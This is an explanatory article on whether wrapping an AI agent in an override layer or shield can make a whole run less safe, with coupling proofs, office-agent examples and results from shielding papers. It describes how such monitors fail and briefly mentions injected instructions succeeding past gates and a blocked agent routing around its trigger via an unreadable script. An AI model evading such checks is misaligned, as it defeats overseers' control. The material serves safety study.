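# Proving that a wrapped AI agent is never less safe than its unwrapped core

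## What the claim compares

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Developers who do not fully trust an agent often leave it unchanged and place a simpler component between it and the outside world. This component inspects each action before it takes effect and replaces any that looks dangerous with a more cautious one, which may be to do nothing. The original agent is the *core*, the added component is the *override layer*, and the two together are the *wrapped agent*.

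A natural claim about such a layer is that, over a whole task, the wrapped agent is no more likely to break a safety rule than the core would be on its own. The layer only steps in to stop something bad, but that isn't enough to prove the claim, which also covers everything that happens after the layer steps in.

### An agent with access to files and payments

An agent that does the office work of a small firm might be able to read, move and delete files, and to pay invoices from the firm's bank account. The firm might give it two rules: the total paid to any single recipient in one day must stay within a cap, and the agent must never delete a file that has no backup. The first rule comes from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which discusses a similar assistant that sends email and transfers money.

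Before each step, the agent has a *history*: the request, all actions so far and all their results. A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action after every possible history. For example, after the morning's post, the core might pay the oldest invoice with probability 0.7 and open the contract folder with probability 0.3. The environment is also *stochastic*, so the same action after the same history can have different results. The bank's server may time out, or a colleague may move the folder. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine a probability distribution over the next state. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) let the policy depend on the entire path to the current state. This is necessary for a language model, because its choices depend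 on everything in its context.

A *run* is one complete sequence of states, observations and actions up to a fixed *horizon*, for instance fifty tool calls. A *violation* is the event that a run breaks the safety rules at least once, so a run with overpayments at calls 12 and 30 counts as one violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where any sequence that breaks it has a beginning that no continuation can repair. A rule that every payment must eventually receive a confirmation does not meet this definition, because the confirmation could always still arrive. Ray uses this rule as an example of what a check placed before each action cannot enforce.

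The chance of a violation depends heavily on the horizon. If each call independently has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in fifty calls is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

### What the layer does at each step

The core reads the history and proposes an action, say a payment of €4,000 to a supplier. A rule called the *trigger* then uses the history and the proposal to decide whether to intervene. If it does not fire, the payment goes out unchanged. If it fires, the *fallback*'s action replaces the proposal. The environment then responds, the result is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. A *terminal fallback* instead ends the run, so the core never acts again.

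Heck and colleagues formalise the layer as a function that takes a history and a proposed choice and returns a choice, without access to the policy behind the proposal. Applying this function at every step turns the core's policy into another policy. The wrapped agent therefore has its own probability of a violation, and the claim compares the two policies in the same environment.

Triggers can be very simple. Those in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python predicates over a tool's arguments and the state of a database. Such a predicate is enough for the payment cap, since it only has to add the proposed amount to today's total and compare the result with the cap. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a layer that intercepts tool calls, file operations and shell commands before they reach the host computer. Other triggers predict unsafe behaviour. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes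 Pro2Guard, a system that models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain and estimates the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state, so the layer can step in before the dangerous call comes up.

Fallbacks differ mainly in what the core has to do next. The gate in Ray's model can allow a call, block it or substitute another. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), the agent has to revise its plan after a block, so the core continues with a refusal in its history. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains a related distinction that aviation engineers draw. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a release condition holds, while an unlatched one returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

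### Simplex and shielding

The design is about thirty years old and comes from control engineering, where its developers first intended it for upgrading feedback control and radar systems while they were running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, also wanted factories to be able to upgrade their control software without stopping production. The standard protection at the time was to run several copies of a program and take the majority's output. They pointed out that if only a minority of the copies is new, the upgrade has no effect, and if the majority is new and contains a bug, the system fails. Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, tolerates errors in the new module. In the original arrangement, as Mehmood et al. (2021) describe it, a decision module watches the state of the system and switches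 from the advanced controller to a baseline controller if staying with the advanced one could end in a safety violation. Engineers have to trust the baseline controller and the decision module, but not the advanced controller.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose someone has verified a slow sorting routine and also has a fast one that nobody can verify. The program lets the fast routine rearrange the list, but not add or remove items, and then checks the output, which takes far less work than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the program runs the slow routine, so the result is correct whatever the fast routine does. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older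 747's, can handle.

Shielding brought the same structure to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and may do damage while it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues adopted an earlier proposal for an automatically constructed "shield" that enforces a system's safety rules while it runs. In one of their two versions, the shield comes after the agent and corrects only unsafe actions. They compute the shield in advance from the safety rule and a cautious, simplified model of the environment, since a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

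### Relative and absolute guarantees

In both traditions the guarantee comes from the layer, and the quality of the core drops out. Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured mechanism keeps the system safe "regardless of the chosen primary controller". That is an *absolute guarantee*: a bound on the wrapped agent's risk that holds whatever the core does. The claim about wrapping is a *relative guarantee*, because it bounds the wrapped agent's risk by the core's:

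P(violation, wrapped) ≤ P(violation, core)

Both probabilities refer to the same task, rules and horizon, and both average over all the chance in the agent and the environment.

A layer that lowers the office agent's risk over fifty calls from 40% to 39% satisfies the inequality, but it is useless to the firm if the firm can tolerate a risk of only 1%. A layer whose trigger never fires is also useless, and it satisfies the inequality because it leaves the risk unchanged. A layer that would rarely intervene can lower the risk only slightly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the core's risk is at most the wrapped agent's risk plus the probability that the core, running unwrapped, ever does something the layer would have stopped. If the trigger would fire in only 1% of the core's runs, no fallback can bring the risk below 39%.

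An absolute guarantee does not imply the relative one, either. A layer that guarantees a risk of at most 10% can still raise a core's risk from 2% to 8%. Requiring two properties that Heck and colleagues define would rule this out. *Strong safety* means that every policy, once shielded, stays within the risk threshold, and *strong permissiveness* means that the shield does not change any policy that was already within it. Together they would imply the relative guarantee, since safe cores would keep their risk and unsafe ones would drop to the threshold or below. Classical shields have both properties when the threshold is zero, but for any threshold strictly between zero and one, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state example in which no shield can have both.

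In the example with a 50% risk threshold, a coin flip sends the run into one of two rooms, each with a safe and a fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room has a risk of exactly 50% and is acceptable, while a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 100%. When the agent is about to take the fatal action in one room, a shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the other.

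Absolute guarantees are also hard to obtain because they require either a trusted fallback with a monitor that triggers early enough, or a model of the environment. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues) assumes such a fallback and monitor for Simplex. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) also relies on a fallback. Its wrapped agent reaches the goal because the fallback provably does, and the theorem involves no comparison with the core. For the office agent, nobody has a model of how suppliers, colleagues and a bank will react, and a fallback that could finish the bookkeeping safely would make the core unnecessary. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors for language-model agents provide only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. A relative guarantee is attractive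 here because it requires no estimate of how risky the core is.

*SPoRt* (2025) gives a weaker relative guarantee. It limits a new policy's risk to a bound on the old policy's risk, multiplied by a factor for every step. With a factor of 1.05, a bound of 1% grows to more than 11% over fifty steps. The inequality above allows no such growth, however long the run.

Engineers have cared about the relative question without writing it as an inequality. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that preventing collisions was its third requirement, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". A faulty navigation unit, for instance, must not lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

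The inequality also does not measure usefulness. A layer that blocks every call satisfies it, as long as doing nothing breaks no rule. A layer can end up this way by accident. When Ray calibrated 23 automated judges to miss at most 5% of violations, all 23 resulting thresholds blocked everything.

### Three strengths of "never less safe"

*Whole-run dominance* is the inequality itself. *One-step dominance* means that, after every history, the wrapped agent's next action is at most as likely as the core's to cause a violation at that step. Blocking achieves this almost automatically. Ray scores a run only by its external effects, and a blocked call has none, so a block can never be the step that breaks a rule.

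*Pathwise dominance* requires pairing runs of the core with runs of the wrapped agent. Suppose one could fix every random outcome in advance, from the bank's time-outs to the random numbers behind the language model's choices, and then run the same day twice, once with the core alone and once with the wrapped agent. A pairing like this, which leaves each agent's own probabilities unchanged, is a *coupling*. A pair contains a *prevented violation* if only the core commits a violation, and an *induced violation* if only the wrapped agent does. Pathwise dominance means that induced violations never occur under the stated coupling.

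Pairs in which both agents violate add equally to both risks, so they cancel:

P(violation, core) − P(violation, wrapped) = P(prevented) − P(induced)

If the layer never induces a violation, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so pathwise dominance implies whole-run dominance. The converse is false. A drop in the violation rate from 40% to 39% may mean that the layer prevented violations in 1% of runs and induced none, or that it prevented them in 11% and induced them in 10%. In the second case, one run in ten goes wrong that would have gone well without the layer. Anyone claiming pathwise dominance has to state the coupling, because whenever whole-run dominance holds, one can construct a pairing with no induced violations by matching every violating run of the wrapped agent with a violating run of the core, whether or not the two have anything else in common.

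One-step dominance differs from both whole-run and pathwise dominance. It is the same as whole-run dominance when the run has a single step, but it does not imply whole-run dominance over longer runs, because a core that is blocked may try another route, such as a script that the trigger cannot read. Pathwise dominance does not imply one-step dominance either. For example, a fallback could break a rule at step 3 only in runs where the core would have broken one at step 9. The fallback would induce no violation, since those runs would have contained one anyway, but it would still be the riskier choice at step 3.

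Measurements suggest that the differences matter in practice. Ray ran a language-model agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate and counted the attacks in which an outsider's planted instructions took effect. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and 5 only in the gated run. With the lighter gate, the counts were 29 and 22, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Any single case may not prove this, because the runs were paired by task, and two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ by chance unless they share their random draws. Still, neither gate showed pathwise dominance under this pairing, and only the stricter one gave good evidence of whole-run dominance.

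A proof of the inequality has to show that the wrapper induces no violations, or that it prevents at least as many as it induces. The standard proofs use a coupling, which pairs each wrapped run with an unwrapped one. They assume that both runs have the same randomness, that adding the wrapper doesn't change the core, and that the fallback adds no hazard of its own.

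## The coupling proof when an override ends the run

The inequality is easiest to prove for a terminal fallback, where the office agent works as usual until the trigger first fires, then stops for the day. Since the wrapped core never acts after an override, we don't have to predict how it would respond to one, which is the hard part when the core resumes. We give the unwrapped core and the wrapped agent the same random numbers, show that they act identically until the first override, and then check what can differ after it.

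### Separating chance from the agent

Take the core's choice between paying the oldest invoice (probability 0.7) and opening the contract folder (0.3). One gets the same behaviour by drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, paying the invoice if U is below 0.7 and opening the folder otherwise. All the chance is now in U, and the action is a fixed function of the history and U:

action = π(history, U)

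This works for any finite list of actions. One divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces as long as the probabilities and checks which piece U falls into. A language model that writes a limited number of tokens has a finite (if astronomically long) list of possible outputs, so it fits this description too. The environment has its own draw, W:

next state = f(state, action, W)

The state contains everything that affects what happens next, including files the agent has never opened, while the history contains only what the agent has seen. Each step uses a fresh U and a fresh W, independent of each other and of all earlier draws. If the bank's server times out on 2% of payments, for example, a W below 0.02 could represent a time-out.

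The coupling uses a single list of random draws, with a U and a W for each of the fifty calls, to run both the core alone and the wrapped agent. A trigger that makes random decisions gets a separate list. Each agent, taken alone, still receives fresh, independent numbers at every step, so it behaves with exactly the probabilities it would have without the coupling. A conclusion about the two probabilities therefore also holds for agents that run on different days and share no draws.

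Both runs have to use the same function π, not just the same probabilities. Suppose the wrapped agent used 1 − U wherever the core uses U. It would still pay the invoice 70% of the time, but with U = 0.2 the core would pay it and the wrapped agent would open the folder. This coupling is valid, but it doesn't help the proof because the runs could diverge before any override.

### Identical runs until the first override

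Let T be the first step at which the trigger fires in the wrapped run, with T infinite if it never fires. We claim that the two runs have the same state and history at the start of every step up to and including T.

Both runs begin with the same request in the same state, so the claim holds at step 1. Suppose it holds at some step t before T.

1. In both runs, the core proposes π(history, U). The histories match and the draw is the same, so the proposals match too, say a payment of €4,000. This line uses the assumption of a fixed core, since adding the layer must not change π. It also uses the shared U.
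2. The trigger does not fire, because t comes before T, so the wrapped agent's payment goes out unchanged. The core's payment goes out as well, since nothing inspects it.
3. In both runs, the environment moves to f(state, payment, W). The states, the payments and the draw all match, so the next states match. This line uses the shared W, and it requires the bank to respond in the same way whether or not a layer has inspected the payment.

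The runs therefore have the same state and history at step t + 1 and, by induction, at step T. The core then proposes the same action in both runs. The unwrapped run executes it, and the wrapped run ends.

These three lines hold whatever the trigger looks for, as long as the layer changes nothing when the trigger doesn't fire. A layer that adds a warning to the core's context before every call fails this requirement even if it never blocks anything.

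Because everything up to T is the same, someone with only a recording of the unwrapped run could find T by applying the trigger to each proposal. The probability of an override is therefore the same whether it is calculated from the wrapped agent or from the core alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* relies on this during training. Its learner trains in an imaginary version of the environment, in which an override sends it to a dead end with a penalty. The training program can produce valid runs of this version without building it. It runs the wrapped agent in the real environment, cuts the record at the first override and fills in the action that the learner had proposed. This works because the two environments behave identically up to that step.

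If the core never sets off the trigger, T is infinite in every run. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) prove a lemma about this case in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. They train agents on images and check every action with an object detector and a formally verified monitor. If the monitor rejects an action, their guard picks a safe action at random. They treat the guard as part of the environment, so it changes the consequences of unsafe actions but not the policy. The lemma says that a policy that gives every unsafe action a probability of zero produces the same transitions with the same probabilities in the guarded environment as in the original, and earns the same expected reward. The proof takes only two sentences because the guard changes nothing unless the policy takes an unsafe action. The lemma doesn't cover runs with an override. The argument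 for overrides that end the run doesn't cover them either, because here the core continues after the random replacement.

### From identical runs to the inequality

We treat a halted run as one in which the agent does nothing for its remaining calls, so that both runs have the same length. There are then three possibilities for any list of draws.

If the trigger never fires, the two runs are the same from beginning to end. Either both contain a violation or neither does.

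If a violation happens before the trigger fires, it is in the part that both runs share, and halting cannot undo it.

If the trigger fires before any violation, the wrapped agent halts, while the core alone continues and may commit a violation later. The proof must assume here that the fallback adds no hazard, meaning that halting never leads to a violation in a run where the core would not have had one. This is plausible for the payment cap and the ban on deleting files without a backup, because an agent that does nothing neither pays nor deletes. Stopping halfway through moving a folder is less obviously harmless. The assumption is slightly weaker than requiring that halting is always safe, since it allows halting to lead to a violation in runs where the core would have committed one anyway.

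In all three cases, a violation in the wrapped run comes with a violation in the core's run. The lists of draws that lead the wrapped agent to a violation are therefore a subset of those that lead the core to one, and a subset cannot have a higher probability than the set that contains it:

P(violation, wrapped) ≤ P(violation, core)

The proof couples the wrapped and unwrapped runs through shared draws and gives pathwise dominance, from which whole-run dominance follows. If halting is always safe, the proof also shows that the wrapper lowers the risk by exactly the probability that the trigger fires before any violation and the core would have gone on to commit one.

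### From 10% to 2%

Suppose that halting is safe and that the core violates the rules in 10% of its runs. The trigger fires in time in 80% of those runs, and it also fires in 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, the core alone would violate the rules in 100. The layer stops 80 of these in time, leaving 20, so the wrapped agent's risk is 2%. The trigger also halts 45 of the 900 harmless runs. Each false alarm loses the firm part of a day's work, but none adds a violation.

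The false-alarm rate doesn't affect the wrapped agent's risk. If the core's risk is p and the trigger catches a share c of the bad runs in time, the wrapped agent's risk is p(1 − c). If false alarms occurred in 50% of harmless runs instead of 5%, the layer would halt 450 of them, but the risk would still be 2%. Timing matters much more, because a trigger that detects every overpayment just after the money has left the account has a catch rate of zero.

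False alarms are free only because the fallback ends the run safely and the calculation counts violations, not completed work. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) does similar bookkeeping for robots, where the wrapper intervenes and the robot then continues. At each stage, the robot has to bind the instruction to the right target and then carry out the movement. Let β be the probability that it has the right target, and γ the probability that it then succeeds. The wrapper intervenes needlessly on a right target with probability ν and misses a wrong one with probability η. After any intervention, the robot succeeds with probability γ̃. The paper's formula for success is:

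β[(1 − ν)γ + νγ̃] + (1 − β)(1 − η)γ̃

Every needless intervention replaces γ with γ̃, so false alarms reduce success whenever the robot does worse after an intervention. Suppose β = 0.9, γ = 0.8 and γ̃ = 0.5, and the wrapper misses 20% of wrong targets. Without the wrapper, the robot succeeds 72% of the time. With false alarms on 5% of right targets, the wrapper raises this to about 75%, but with false alarms on 50% it lowers it to about 63%. The formula also assumes that, given whether the target is right, an intervention is no more likely in runs that would have failed anyway. The calculation for the office agent doesn't need this assumption, because its 80% and 5% are already shares of whole runs.

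### Induced minus prevented

Since pairs in which both agents violate cancel out, the change in risk is the share of induced violations minus the share of prevented ones:

P(violation, wrapped) − P(violation, core) = P(induced) − P(prevented)

This is an exact identity, and it uses none of the three assumptions. It holds for every coupling and every fallback, including one that hands control back to the core. The coupling only affects how the difference splits into its two parts. For the core with a 10% risk, sharing the draws gives a very different split from running the two agents independently:

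| Pairing | Both violate | Prevented | Induced | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draws | 2% | 8% | 0% | −8 points |
| Independent draws | 0.2% | 9.8% | 1.8% | −8 points |

In 1.8% of pairs with independent draws, the wrapped agent commits a violation and the core doesn't. The layer caused none of these violations, which happened only because the two agents' random draws differed.

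*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues for shared draws in a different setting, where the aim is to stop an agent from disturbing its surroundings unnecessarily. In its example, the baseline policy is to stand still in a room that contains a vase, and a person walks in with a probability of 10%. The agent should not interfere with the person if one walks in, and should not break the vase otherwise. Averaging over both cases mixes the two requirements, so the paper proposes comparing the agent with its baseline under the same random seed, which fixes whether the person was going to walk in.

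### How far the layer can move the risk

A prevented or an induced violation can only occur in a pair whose runs differ, and with shared draws the runs can only differ after an override. Neither probability can therefore exceed the probability of an override, and nor can the difference between them:

|P(violation, wrapped) − P(violation, core)| ≤ P(override)

The bound requires the fixed core and the shared draws, but not a safe fallback. It also holds when the core resumes, because the proof doesn't depend on what happens after the override. One half of the bound limits how much a layer can reduce the risk, and is familiar from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. The other half limits how much a bad fallback can increase the risk. If a layer intervenes in one run in a thousand, it can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, even if its fallback breaks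 a rule every time.

The bound is loose for an ordinary layer. In the example, the trigger fires in 125 of 1,000 runs, assuming it never fires late. With an override probability of 12.5%, the bound allows any wrapped risk from 0% to 22.5%, and the actual wrapped risk is 2%.

Cryptographers use the same argument to compare two versions of a program. Bellare and Rogaway, in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, call two programs "identical-until-bad" if their code differs only in what they do after setting a flag named *bad*, which stays true once set. In their fundamental lemma, they prove that when an attacker tries to tell the programs apart, the probability of any given verdict differs between the two by at most the probability that the flag is set. If the flag is rarely set, the programs are therefore practically interchangeable. They also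 show that the flag is equally likely to be set in both programs, which corresponds to finding T in a recording of the core alone. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of games*, uses a similar lemma for the same purpose, which Bellare and Rogaway describe as a version in terms of conditional probabilities.

The argument also works when the two runs differ slightly. *NeuronSifter* (2026), which describes an agent for prioritising interventions on the central nervous system, uses it to compare two versions of a simulation. As long as the two histories match, both versions run the same policy with the same random draws. If the probability that the next states differ has a small upper bound at each step, the probability that the paths ever differ is at most the sum of those bounds over the whole run. For the office agent, this covers a layer that slightly changes how the environment responds, perhaps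 because the inspection delays payments. If the delay changes the result of any one call with a probability of at most 0.1%, the probability that it changes any result in fifty calls is at most 5%. The wrapped agent's risk is then at most the core's risk plus 5 percentage points. For a core with a risk of 2%, the bound is 7%, which is too loose to be much of a guarantee.

A similar bound applies to usefulness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves that replacing every override with a dead end lowers the core's average reward by at most the override probability times the highest total reward a run can earn, plus any penalty for the override itself. With overrides in 12.5% of runs and no penalty, the office agent would lose on average at most an eighth of the highest possible reward.

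### Why the trigger's accuracy doesn't matter

The same proof would work for a trigger that ignored the agent and never inspected a payment. Suppose such a trigger has a 2% chance of firing at each call, and all the core's violations happen at call 25. The trigger fires at or before call 25 in about 40% of runs, which cuts the core's risk from 10% to about 6%. It also ends about 64% of runs before they complete their fifty calls. A firm that checked only whether violations had gone down would conclude that the layer worked.

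An accurate trigger can do worse than a random one if it detects the wrong thing. If it fires in half of the harmless runs and in none of the bad ones, the wrapped agent's risk is 10%, the same as the core's, and the firm loses the rest of the day's work in 450 runs out of 1,000. But as long as halting is safe, no trigger can push the risk above 10%.

How far the risk falls depends entirely on what the trigger can detect and how early. Hunt and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm with and without their guard in four simulated environments. Without the guard, the algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the environment, and with it, none in any of the four. The guard achieved this because its monitor had a correct model of how objects in the simulation move and its detector located them accurately enough. The coupling proof would hold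 even for a monitor with no information about the environment.

A fairer test of a trigger compares it with a random one that halts as many runs. The trigger in the example fires in 12.5% of runs. Halting a random 12.5% of runs before the first call would prevent 12.5% of the violations and lower the risk from 10% to 8.75%. The remaining drop, from 8.75% to 2%, comes from choosing the right runs to stop.

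## Why safer single steps can make a whole run less safe

When an override doesn't end the run, the core carries on from wherever the replacement leaves it. A layer can therefore make the whole run less safe even if every replacement is safer than the action it replaces.

### Reweighting the core's choices

Suppose a model estimates, for each action a that the core might take next, the probability p(a) that the action is safe. If the core chooses a with probability π(a), its one-step safety is the average of p over its own choices, E[p] = Σ π(a)p(a). Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, build a layer that multiplies each action's probability by its estimated safety and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

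π⁺(a) = π(a)p(a) / E[p]

In their driving example, a sensor puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The core accelerates half the time, and the layer makes it accelerate less often. An override layer can get the same result without knowing the core's action probabilities π. It accepts each proposed action a with probability p(a), the probability that a is safe, and requests another whenever it rejects one.

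Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy's one-step safety is at least the core's in every state. A short proof uses the variance of p. The new one-step safety is Σ π⁺(a)p(a), which equals E[p²]/E[p]. The variance, E[p²] − E[p]², cannot be negative, so E[p²] is at least E[p]², and dividing by E[p] gives

E[p²] / E[p] ≥ E[p]

The improvement is the variance divided by E[p], so the layer doesn't improve one-step safety if all the core's likely actions are equally safe. Suppose the core is equally likely to pay an invoice, which has an estimated safety of 0.9, or delete a folder, which has an estimated safety of 0.5. Its one-step safety is 0.70. After reweighting, it pays the invoice with probability 0.45/0.70, or about 0.643, and its one-step safety rises to 0.53/0.70, or about 0.757.

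The theorem is about estimated safety, p(a). If an action's true safety is q(a), the reweighted policy's true one-step safety is E[pq]/E[p], which is at least E[q] only if p and q aren't negatively correlated across the core's choices. A model that swapped the safety estimates for the invoice and the folder would lower the true figure from 0.70 to about 0.64.

A model can also leave out something that only matters a few steps later. In one of their experiments, agents learned to drive round a track without straying onto the grass. Hunt and colleagues' guard had a perfect record in their own simulations, but here it led to 18% more violations during training than no guard, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's inertia, and a fast car can still be on the track when it is already too late to keep it there. These agents were still learning, so their cores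 were not fixed and the result isn't a direct test of the claim about wrapping.

### A safer action that leads to a worse state

The office agent has to clear an old project folder. The core proposes running the firm's archiving script, which backs up every file before deleting it. The script has a 5% chance of missing a backup, and running it finishes the task. But the trigger fires on any bulk deletion, so the fallback runs instead. It deletes only the temporary files, with a 1% chance that one of them has no backup.

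The core now resumes with a half-cleared folder and deletes the remaining files one at a time, without the script. The trigger ignores single deletions. Suppose the core has a 20% chance of deleting something without a backup along the way. The wrapped agent's total risk is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.208

The core alone would have had a 5% risk. One-step dominance holds throughout, because the fallback's 1% risk is lower than the script's 5%, and the two agents take the same action after every other history. The layer has still raised the risk by almost 16 percentage points. If this situation comes up in one run in ten, the layer adds about 1.6 points to the agent's overall risk.

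A more careful fallback would hardly help. If the layer refused the script and deleted nothing, the total risk would still be 20%. The original fallback would be as safe as the unwrapped core only if the resumed core's risk were at most 0.04/0.99, or about 4%. The argument must compare the risk over the rest of the run, not just at the next step.

### Waiting too long

A layer can also do harm without moving the agent to a worse state. Suppose the office agent has started a tool that synchronises two folders, and at every call the tool has a 1% chance of deleting a file without a backup. The core proposes to shut the tool down, which carries a one-off risk of 5% but removes the danger for good. The layer compares 5% with 1% and makes the agent wait. At the next call, the core makes the same proposal and the layer blocks it for the same reason.

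After ten waits, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the tool is still running. Shutting it down then would raise the total to about 14%. If the layer makes the agent wait at all fifty calls, the risk reaches 39.5%, even though waiting was the safer choice at each call taken alone.

Looking further ahead helps only if the layer looks far enough. Waiting carries a 4.9% risk over five calls, which is less than the shutdown's 5%, so a layer that looks five calls ahead blocks the shutdown. At the next call, it looks five calls ahead again and blocks the shutdown again. The shutdown becomes the safer option only when the layer looks six calls ahead, because the risk of waiting is then 5.9%.

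Computation time rises quickly with longer horizons. In a game modelled on Pac-Man, Yang and colleagues extended their safety model from one step to two and then three. Their normalised count of violations fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.57, while the time per evaluation rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. A four-step model took 27 seconds per evaluation, and they give no safety result for it.

### How δ-shields choose what to block

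With a full model of the environment, a layer can take the whole future into account. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, do this with a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in such a model. They score each action by the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the action and then follows the safest possible policy. Their *δ-shield* allows an action if

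δ × (risk of the action) ≤ lowest risk of any action in that state

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0. When δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The rule compares actions with each other because in some states every option is dangerous, and a fixed risk limit would leave the agent with no allowed actions.

A δ-shield that looked far enough ahead would handle the synchronisation tool correctly. Shutting the tool down now carries a 5% risk, and waiting one call before shutting it down carries a 5.95% risk, so the shield would never block the shutdown.

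The archiving script is harder because the score assumes the safest possible policy after the action, while the core continues with its own. Suppose the fallback leaves 22 files to delete, each with a 1% chance of having no backup. The agent could remove the risk for the first 21 by checking for a backup before deleting each one, but this core never checks. The last file can't be checked, so its 1% risk is unavoidable. With δ = 0.5, the shield works as follows.

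1. The script has a risk of 5%. The fallback followed by the safest policy has a risk of 1.99%, from the temporary files and the last file. Since 5% is more than twice 1.99%, the shield blocks the script.
2. At each of the next 21 files, checking first leaves a total risk of 1%, and deleting without a check leaves 1.99%, again assuming perfect care afterwards. This is just under twice as much, so the shield allows it.

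The core skips every check, and the wrapped agent's risk is 1 − 0.99²³, or 20.6%, compared with 5% for the core alone. So a δ-shield can break the relative guarantee even with a perfect model of the environment. Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield never removes the safest actions, so the lowest achievable risk in every state stays the same, but this doesn't protect a core that chooses other actions.

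δ-shields don't provide an absolute guarantee either. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a run of three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of a violation. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the firm tolerates a total risk of 20%. One risky choice gives 19%, which is acceptable, but two give 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. At both steps, the δ-shield compares the same two numbers, 19% for the risky action and 10% for the harmless one. With δ = 0.5 it allows both risky actions, and with δ = 0.6 it blocks both. No value of δ allows exactly one.

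They also prove that a δ-shield can fail at the first step. For any δ and any threshold strictly between zero and one, there is an environment in which the shield allows an action that puts the risk above the threshold, whatever the agent does next. For example, with δ = 0.5 and a threshold of 10%, the safest action might have a risk of 10%, and the shield would also allow one with a risk of 14.1%. In another environment, where no policy can exceed the threshold, the same shield blocks an action unnecessarily.

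Every test environment in the experiments had a policy that avoided all risk, so the original δ-shield blocked every risky action whatever the value of δ. The experiments therefore also included an additive version. In one test, a device had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. The core ignored safety and had a 47.9% probability of eventually reaching a bad state. The additive shield allowed all of the core's choices at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20%, so the risk stayed at 47.9%.

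The relative guarantee still holds here. Across all 36 combinations of environment, core and threshold, none of the shields tested raised the core's risk by more than simulation error. The results are therefore evidence that δ-shields often protect too little, but not that they commonly make agents worse.

### Keeping track of past risk

In the three-step example, whether the second risky action is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first, so a correct shield has to keep track of what has happened. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield* with a risk budget equal to the threshold minus the lowest achievable risk, here 20% − 10%, or 10 percentage points. The first risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which uses 9 points. The second would use another 8.1 points (9 multiplied by the 90% chance of getting that far). Only 1 point is left, so the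 shield blocks the second action and the total risk stays at 19%.

This budget covers only the path the run has taken, and the shield assumes that the agent would behave perfectly on every other path. In the earlier example of two rooms that each contain a fatal action, either fatal action uses 50 points, the whole budget for a 50% threshold. The shield allows the action in whichever room the run enters, so a core that would take it in both still has a risk of 100%. In simulations of a drone delivery task, the optimistic shield left one core with a risk of 58.6% when the threshold was 20%. A *pessimistic shield*, which assumes that the agent would behave as badly as possible on every other path, does guarantee that the risk stays within the threshold, but it blocked about as much as a classical shield that allows only the safest actions.

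Their most useful shields avoid both assumptions. Each shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. Choices from recorded runs are then added one by one, and each is kept only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold. In the same delivery task, with a threshold of 20%, a shield that used the full history allowed 74.3% of the core's choices, while one that looked only at the current state allowed 16%. In the battery task with the same threshold, however, the shield without memory allowed slightly more, 92.4% against 90.8%. Without memory, a choice recorded in one run applies to every later run that reaches the same state, so the shield learns faster from the same data.

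In practice, most probabilistic shields still have no memory. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses such a shield to keep the computation manageable. The shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the next few steps below a limit, and it ignores any risk the agent has already taken. The agent may still reach a state where no action meets the limit, and the shield then allows only actions that are almost as safe as the safest one available.

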